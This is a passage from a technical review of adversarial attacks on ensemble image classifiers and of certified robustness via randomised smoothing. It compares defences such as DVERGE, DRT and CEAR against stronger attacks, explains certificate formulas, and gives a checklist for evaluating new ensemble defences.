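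Summed logits were also the most robust of the three rules in most of these tests. Under MORA at ε = 0.01, an ensemble of three DVERGE members was 36.8% accurate with summed logits, 25.3% with averaged probabilities and 22.9% with a vote. By contrast, Devvrit and colleagues found that a vote of adversarially trained networks beat their sum. A test of adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at ε = 0.03 suggests a possible reason for the difference.

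| Three members combined by | Initial estimate | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Vote | 59.1% | 40.0% | 38.2% |
| Summed logits | 44.8% | 42.7% | 42.6% |

Voting initially appeared 14 points better than the other rules, but it was about four points worse under MORA. Devvrit and colleagues tried several differentiable substitutes for the vote, but not the one MORA uses, so the advantage they found for voting might also shrink under MORA.

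AutoAttack and MORA agree closely in the other two rows, so AutoAttack seems adequate for adversarially trained ensembles that average or sum their members' outputs. When a defence relies mainly on diversity, AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by ten points or more.

Yu and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that larger ensembles can harm robustness. With averaged probabilities, going from three to eight adversarially trained members lowered accuracy under MORA from 42.7% to 39.4%, but raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7%. DVERGE's loss has one term for every other member, so training a larger ensemble may put more weight on diversity and less on robustness. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from the effect of the number of members.

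### ARC and randomly selected members

When an ensemble picks one member at random for each query, the attacker tries to lower its expected accuracy, which is the sum of the selection probabilities of the members that still classify the input correctly. ARC, the attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, targets this quantity directly.

At each step, ARC takes the members in order of their selection probability. It approximates each one by a linear function and computes the distance and direction to the nearest decision boundary. It then moves the current perturbation far enough in that direction to fool the member, shortens the result to fit the step size, and keeps it only if expected accuracy doesn't rise. With the two orthogonal members and the budget of 1.2, ARC first moves along one axis and fools one member. Its next candidate fools the other member instead, which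 doesn't lower expected accuracy any further. Expected accuracy is therefore 50%, the lowest possible with this budget, since fooling both members would take a budget above 1.41.

The paper proves that, for linear two-class members, ARC will find a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists and all the members classify the clean input correctly. The perturbation it finds may not be the best available. The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because ARC relies on a linear approximation of them.

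The main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), which pairs an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on perturbations made against the first. With two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the pair was 61.1% accurate under PGD on the expected loss but 40.7% under ARC. The second network resisted attacks on the first but had 0% accuracy when attacked directly. At the same ε, the accuracy of three DVERGE members with equal selection probabilities fell from 43.4% under PGD to 14.9% under ARC.

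The paper concludes that BAT pairs are less robust than one adversarially trained network, citing 45.7% accuracy for a single ResNet-20, but that figure was measured under PGD. Under ARC the single network was 42.4% accurate, which shrinks the pair's disadvantage from five points to less than two. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the pair was more accurate than the single network under ARC, at 52.0% compared with 49.0%. The results do establish that most of the apparent 15-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from a weak attack.

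Random noise caused a similar problem for *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence. It feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions to one network and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. A re-evaluation later that year found that the noise and the way the predictions are combined caused severe gradient masking. Attacks adapted to both sharply lowered the defence's robust accuracy. An ensemble can therefore mask gradients even when its members are layers of a single network.

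### Small budgets and the usual benchmark

Most of the original tests of these ensembles used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 or 0.02, while the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark uses 8/255, or about 0.031. The difference greatly affects ensembles trained without ordinary adversarial training. An ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept 55.6% accuracy under MORA at 0.01 but only 2.3% at 0.03. With summed logits it kept 4.4% at 0.03, the highest accuracy Yu and colleagues found at that budget for any ensemble trained without ordinary adversarial training.

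At a perturbation budget of 0.03, adversarial training improves robustness far more than any of the diversity methods alone. An ensemble that averages the probabilities of three adversarially trained DVERGE members kept 42.7% accuracy under MORA. At almost the same budget, Li and colleagues later reported 51.8% under AutoAttack for CEAT, which also trains on perturbed images. AutoAttack and MORA gave closely matching results on adversarially trained DVERGE members, which makes the CEAT figure more credible, although nobody appears to have tested CEAT with MORA.

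Results at small budgets can show whether a method helps at all before the attack overwhelms it, but a 50% score at ε = 0.01 isn't comparable to a 50% score at 8/255. Even at ε = 0.01, plain adversarial training of five members scored 69.6% in Yang and colleagues' tests, well above anything in the MORA table at that budget.

### Tests for a new ensemble defence

Given these failures, researchers who propose a new ensemble defence should do at least the following.

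1. Report clean accuracy and accuracy at several budgets, including 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and continue to budgets so large that every attack should succeed.
2. Run PGD with several random starts and enough steps that accuracy stops falling, and keep any successful perturbation found along the way.
3. Repeat the attack with a loss based on logits, and with the members' logits summed even if the deployed ensemble averages probabilities or votes.
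4. Attack single members and small groups of members, then try the results on the whole ensemble. MORA does this systematically for fixed ensembles and ARC for randomly selected members.
5. Run AutoAttack and a transfer attack from a second copy of the defence, trained with a different random seed. If the transfer attack or Square Attack beats the white-box attacks, fix the white-box attacks first.
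6. For CW and EAD, search for c on each image and publish the perturbation lengths with the success rate.
7. Combine all attacks that share a budget into one worst-case accuracy.
8. Put an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size through the same attacks, and repeat the training of both with several seeds.

Releasing the trained members is as important as any item on the list. Yu and colleagues could test the published ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles directly, but they had to retrain TRS and got a much less accurate model.

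## Certified robustness for diverse ensembles

Even a strong set of attacks can miss a successful perturbation, so some researchers look instead for certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within some radius changes the model's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r, and it can understate the model's robustness.

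*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a known Lipschitz constant gives a robustness certificate with a single forward pass. But the product of the layers' constants is usually too loose a bound to certify a useful radius. Most work on ensembles uses randomised smoothing instead.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. If the base classifier returns that label with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

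R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is 1.16.

Adding a perturbation δ to an image shifts all of its noisy copies by δ. Among base classifiers that return the label with probability p around the original image, this probability drops most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so it also holds for an ensemble.

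A program has to estimate p by sampling. It typically uses 100,000 noisy copies and a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Even if all the copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8σ. If the limit is one half or less, the program issues no certificate.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed classifier was 67% accurate on clean images. At radius 3, they needed σ = 1 and certified 12%, with 44% clean accuracy.

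### Diversity-regularised training

Several of the researchers behind TRS also studied certificates for ensembles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, call a member's margin the probability it gives the right label minus the probability it gives a rival. For an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities, let m be the average margin at an image and g the gradient of that average. If every class probability is β-smooth, no perturbation within radius r can change the prediction as long as, for every rival,

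‖g‖₂ ≤ m/r − βr

If the ensemble is robust at radius r, then ‖g‖₂ ≤ m/r + βr. The two conditions are identical for linear members, and the gap between them widens as the curvature or the radius increases.

Suppose two members each have a margin of 0.5 and a margin gradient of length 0.5. With β = 0, each member alone is robust up to a radius of 1, and their average is robust up to 1.41 if the gradients are orthogonal. With β = 1, the condition guarantees a radius of only 0.50 for one member and 0.55 for the pair, so curvature removes most of the benefit of orthogonality.

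Yang, Li and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. Strictly speaking, their conditions require the average gradient to be small relative to the margin, so identical members with small gradients can also meet them.

Smoothing produces low curvature without the penalty that TRS needs. Averaging any network's predicted probability over Gaussian noise makes it β-smooth with β = 2/σ². However, the margin can't exceed 1, so with this β the condition can't certify a radius above about 0.71σ. The reported certificates therefore come from Cohen and colleagues' formula, and the theorem only guides training.

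Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), minimises

Σᵢ Jᵢ + ρ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖∇mᵢ + ∇mⱼ‖₂ − ρ₂ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (mᵢ + mⱼ)

where mᵢ is member i's margin over its strongest rival. In each training step, the program adds noise to the images and computes every member's ordinary loss. It applies the other two terms only to pairs of members that both classify the noisy image correctly.

Unlike a cosine penalty, the gradient term also penalizes long gradients. Two orthogonal gradients of length 2 have a sum of length 2.83, while two parallel gradients of length 1 have a sum of length 2, so the term penalizes the parallel pair less.

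The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-110s trained on noisy images. Each ensemble has three members and averages their probabilities.

| Model | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% |
| Plain ensemble | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% |
| Ensemble with GAL | 82.2% | 53.6% | 27.6% | 15.4% |
| Gradient term only | 81.0% | 55.6% | 30.6% | 20.2% |
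| Margin term only | 81.1% | 54.6% | 29.4% | 17.2% |
| Full DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| One member of the DRT ensemble | 81.4% | 56.2% | 33.6% | 24.2% |

At radius 1.5, DRT's certified accuracy was nine points higher than the plain ensemble's. But a single DRT member did almost as well as all three together, so most of the gain at that radius came from making each member more robust under noise, and little from combining members with different weaknesses. GAL, which penalises only the cosine between gradients, did no better than the plain ensemble at any of the nonzero radii in the table. This matches the TRS ablation, where the cosine penalty alone gave no robustness under PGD.

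Each DRT figure is the best at that radius among ensembles trained with different noise levels and penalty weights, so the figures in the row don't all come from one ensemble. The ensemble that certified 24.9% at radius 1.5 was only 51.2% accurate on clean images. A plain ensemble trained with more noise had similar clean accuracy, 50.4%, and certified 15.9% at that radius, so DRT's gain remains at nearly equal clean accuracy.

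DRT also raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 24.2% to 30.3% for networks already trained with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training adapted to smoothing. On ImageNet, for networks trained with noise alone, it raised certified accuracy at radius 3 from 14.4% to 18.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.2% to 52.2%.

### Averaging out the effect of noise

Ensembles can certify larger radii without any diversity penalty. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the logits of networks that differed only in their random seed. Noise makes each network's margin vary from copy to copy, and averaging cancels part of this variation. If the effects of noise on any two of k members have correlation ζ, the variance of the average margin, as a fraction of one member's, is

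(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

Suppose each member's margin over a single rival class is normally distributed under noise, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A member is then right on 84% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5. With ten members and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 55% of a single member's, the ensemble is right on 91% of the copies, and the radius rises to 0.67. More members could raise it to at most 0.71. Averaging helps only if the mean margin is positive, because with a negative mean it makes the ensemble wrong on more of the copies.

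For linear members, this is the same effect as gradient diversity. As in Ross and colleagues' derivation of their penalty, ζ equals the gradient similarity S, and the formula gives the same increase in radius as the linear theory of orthogonal gradients.

Deep networks are different because the noise is so large. With σ = 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 28, much too far for the gradient at the original image to predict the effect. The reduction in variance depends on whether the members make different errors across the noisy copies, which they can do even if their gradients at the original image are not orthogonal. The variance falls whenever ζ is below 1.

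Horváth and colleagues compared average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using ResNet-110s.

| Training | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 |
| Consistency under noise | 0.708 | 0.756 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 |

Averaging helped least when training had already made individual networks more stable under noise. Ensembles of three to five networks gave most of the benefit. Three ResNet-20s trained on noise beat a single ResNet-110 trained the same way, even though together they had only 47% of its parameters, so the gain doesn't depend on the ensemble being larger than the single network.

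Extra computation alone does not explain the ensemble's gain. For one example image with 1,000 noisy copies, going from one network to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%. Giving one network 50 times as many copies raised it by only 28%, because extra copies improve the estimate of p without changing p.

DRT's gain at the same noise level was similar. Its three-member ensemble had an average radius of 0.687, 15% above a single network in the same tests, while a plain ensemble of three gained 4%. Horváth and colleagues' plain ensemble of ten gained 21% over their single network, which was weaker than the one in DRT's tests. These comparisons use different ensemble sizes and baselines, so they don't show which method is better.

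### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with two steps meant to smooth the members' decision boundaries and make them differ. First, five student networks learn from a teacher network's softened predictions on noisy images, each with a different softening temperature. Second, in the full method, the noise level also varies between members, from half to one and a half times a base value. However, the loss does not penalize the members' gradients.

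CEAR combines the members' probabilities using either a weighted average or the geometric median. The weighted average gives more influence to members with higher certified accuracy on a validation set. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probability vectors, which limits the influence of any one extreme member.

The certificate uses Cohen and colleagues' formula, with the whole ensemble as the base classifier. The baselines were a single smoothed network and SWEEN, the weighted averaging method in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020). For each radius, the table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best of three noise levels.

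| Model | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 20% | 9% |
| CEAR, median, same noise for all members | 51% | 25% | 11% |
| CEAR, weighted average, varied noise | 49% | 23% | 15% |

CEAR beat both baselines, but the baselines were weak. In the DRT tests, a single ResNet-110 trained on noise certified 47.4%, 23.1% and 13.6% at these radii, close to CEAR's results with five ResNet-110s. DRT certified 57.9%, 34.2% and 24.9% with three ResNet-110s. Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with DRT or with Horváth and colleagues' ensembles.

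Varying the noise did not always improve certified accuracy. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, it lowered certified accuracy from 25% to 17% with the geometric median and raised it only from 22% to 23% with the weighted average. At σ = 1 and the same radius, it raised certified accuracy with the weighted average by five percentage points.

Some of the published numbers also look wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at 0.5 with the same noise, which is impossible because any input certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4.

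CEAR also adds noise to the input at prediction time to vary its logits and make the gradient harder for an attacker to follow. This deliberate gradient masking provides no certified robustness, because the certificate depends only on how often the ensemble returns the same label across the noisy copies used for smoothing.

The attack results are separate from the certificates, and they are weaker evidence than they look. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time against CEAR with weighted averaging, 60.1% against SWEEN and 96.6% against the single network. But Sadig and colleagues attacked one ensemble member at a time and tested the resulting images on the whole ensemble, while they attacked the single network directly. An attacker who targets all the members together and averages the gradient over many noise draws could do better. Most of the images on which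 the attack failed also have no certificate covering it, because the budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.66, and CEAR certified at most 15% of images even at radius 1.5.

### Pixel limits and computing costs

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that it is impossible to guarantee a larger ℓ2 ball when only p is known about the base classifier. An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ attacks, but only up to the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images with three colour channels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of only about two-thirds of one brightness step in every value.

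Converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ is more useful on CIFAR-10. With SmoothAdv, a DRT ensemble certified 50.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, which covers every ℓ∞ attack up to 0.0135. TRS also reached 50.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01, but this was measured against one attack, PGD, and is not a guarantee. The certified ensemble used larger networks and was 71.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 86.7% for TRS.

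At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just large enough to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best DRT ensemble had a certified accuracy of 24.1%. CEAT had a much higher accuracy of 51.8% under AutoAttack at nearly the same budget, but a stronger attack could lower it.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, a three-member ensemble needs 300,000 network evaluations to certify each one. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must also classify many noisy copies of each image.

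Horváth and colleagues reduced the computation needed to certify a radius chosen in advance. Their program starts with 100 noisy copies of the image and moves on to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the result is still unclear. It also stops evaluating members once the first five agree. For ten networks on CIFAR-10, this made certification between 10 and 67 times as fast, depending on the radius and noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced sampling in the image space with calculations on the output probabilities, and cut the computation per image nearly tenfold.

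### Certificates that do not carry over

Smoothing the whole ensemble gives a valid certificate for any combination rule, but certifying the members separately and then combining them may not. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines cascades, which query the members in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. If no member certifies its answer, the cascade returns the last member's prediction without a certificate.

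Suppose inputs lie on a line and the certified radius is 1. The first member predicts "dog" above zero and "cat" below, so it can certify its prediction only for inputs more than 1 away from zero. The second member always predicts "cat". At 0.5, the first member has no certificate, so the cascade returns the second member's certified "cat". At 1.2, which is only 0.7 away from 0.5, the first member certifies "dog" and the cascade returns "dog". The cascade's certificate at 0.5 is therefore false, even though both members' certificates are correct.

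Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such points and ran it on published cascades. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3%, but the attack reduced its actual accuracy to 11.2%. Its best member alone had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 64.9% kept 58.2% under attack, still above its best member's certified 52.7%. Accuracy under attack fell below the best member's certified accuracy in seven of the fifteen tests, all seven on MNIST.

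The members' certificates can certify a majority vote if the winning label's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. The label then wins even if every uncertified member switches to the same rival. For example, if two of three members have certified votes for "cat", the majority vote is certified whatever the third does. The same two certificates would not protect an average of the members' probabilities, because a confident third member could outweigh the other two.

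Under this rule, members can be too diverse. Suppose three members each certify 50 of 100 images. If each pair of members shares a different 25 images, the vote certifies 75, because two members certify each one. If all three certify the same 50, the vote certifies only those 50, no more than a single member does. If each instead certifies a separate set of 33, the vote certifies none, because no image is certified by two members. Mangal and colleagues found this balance difficult to achieve on realistic data and left designing a suitable training method to future work.
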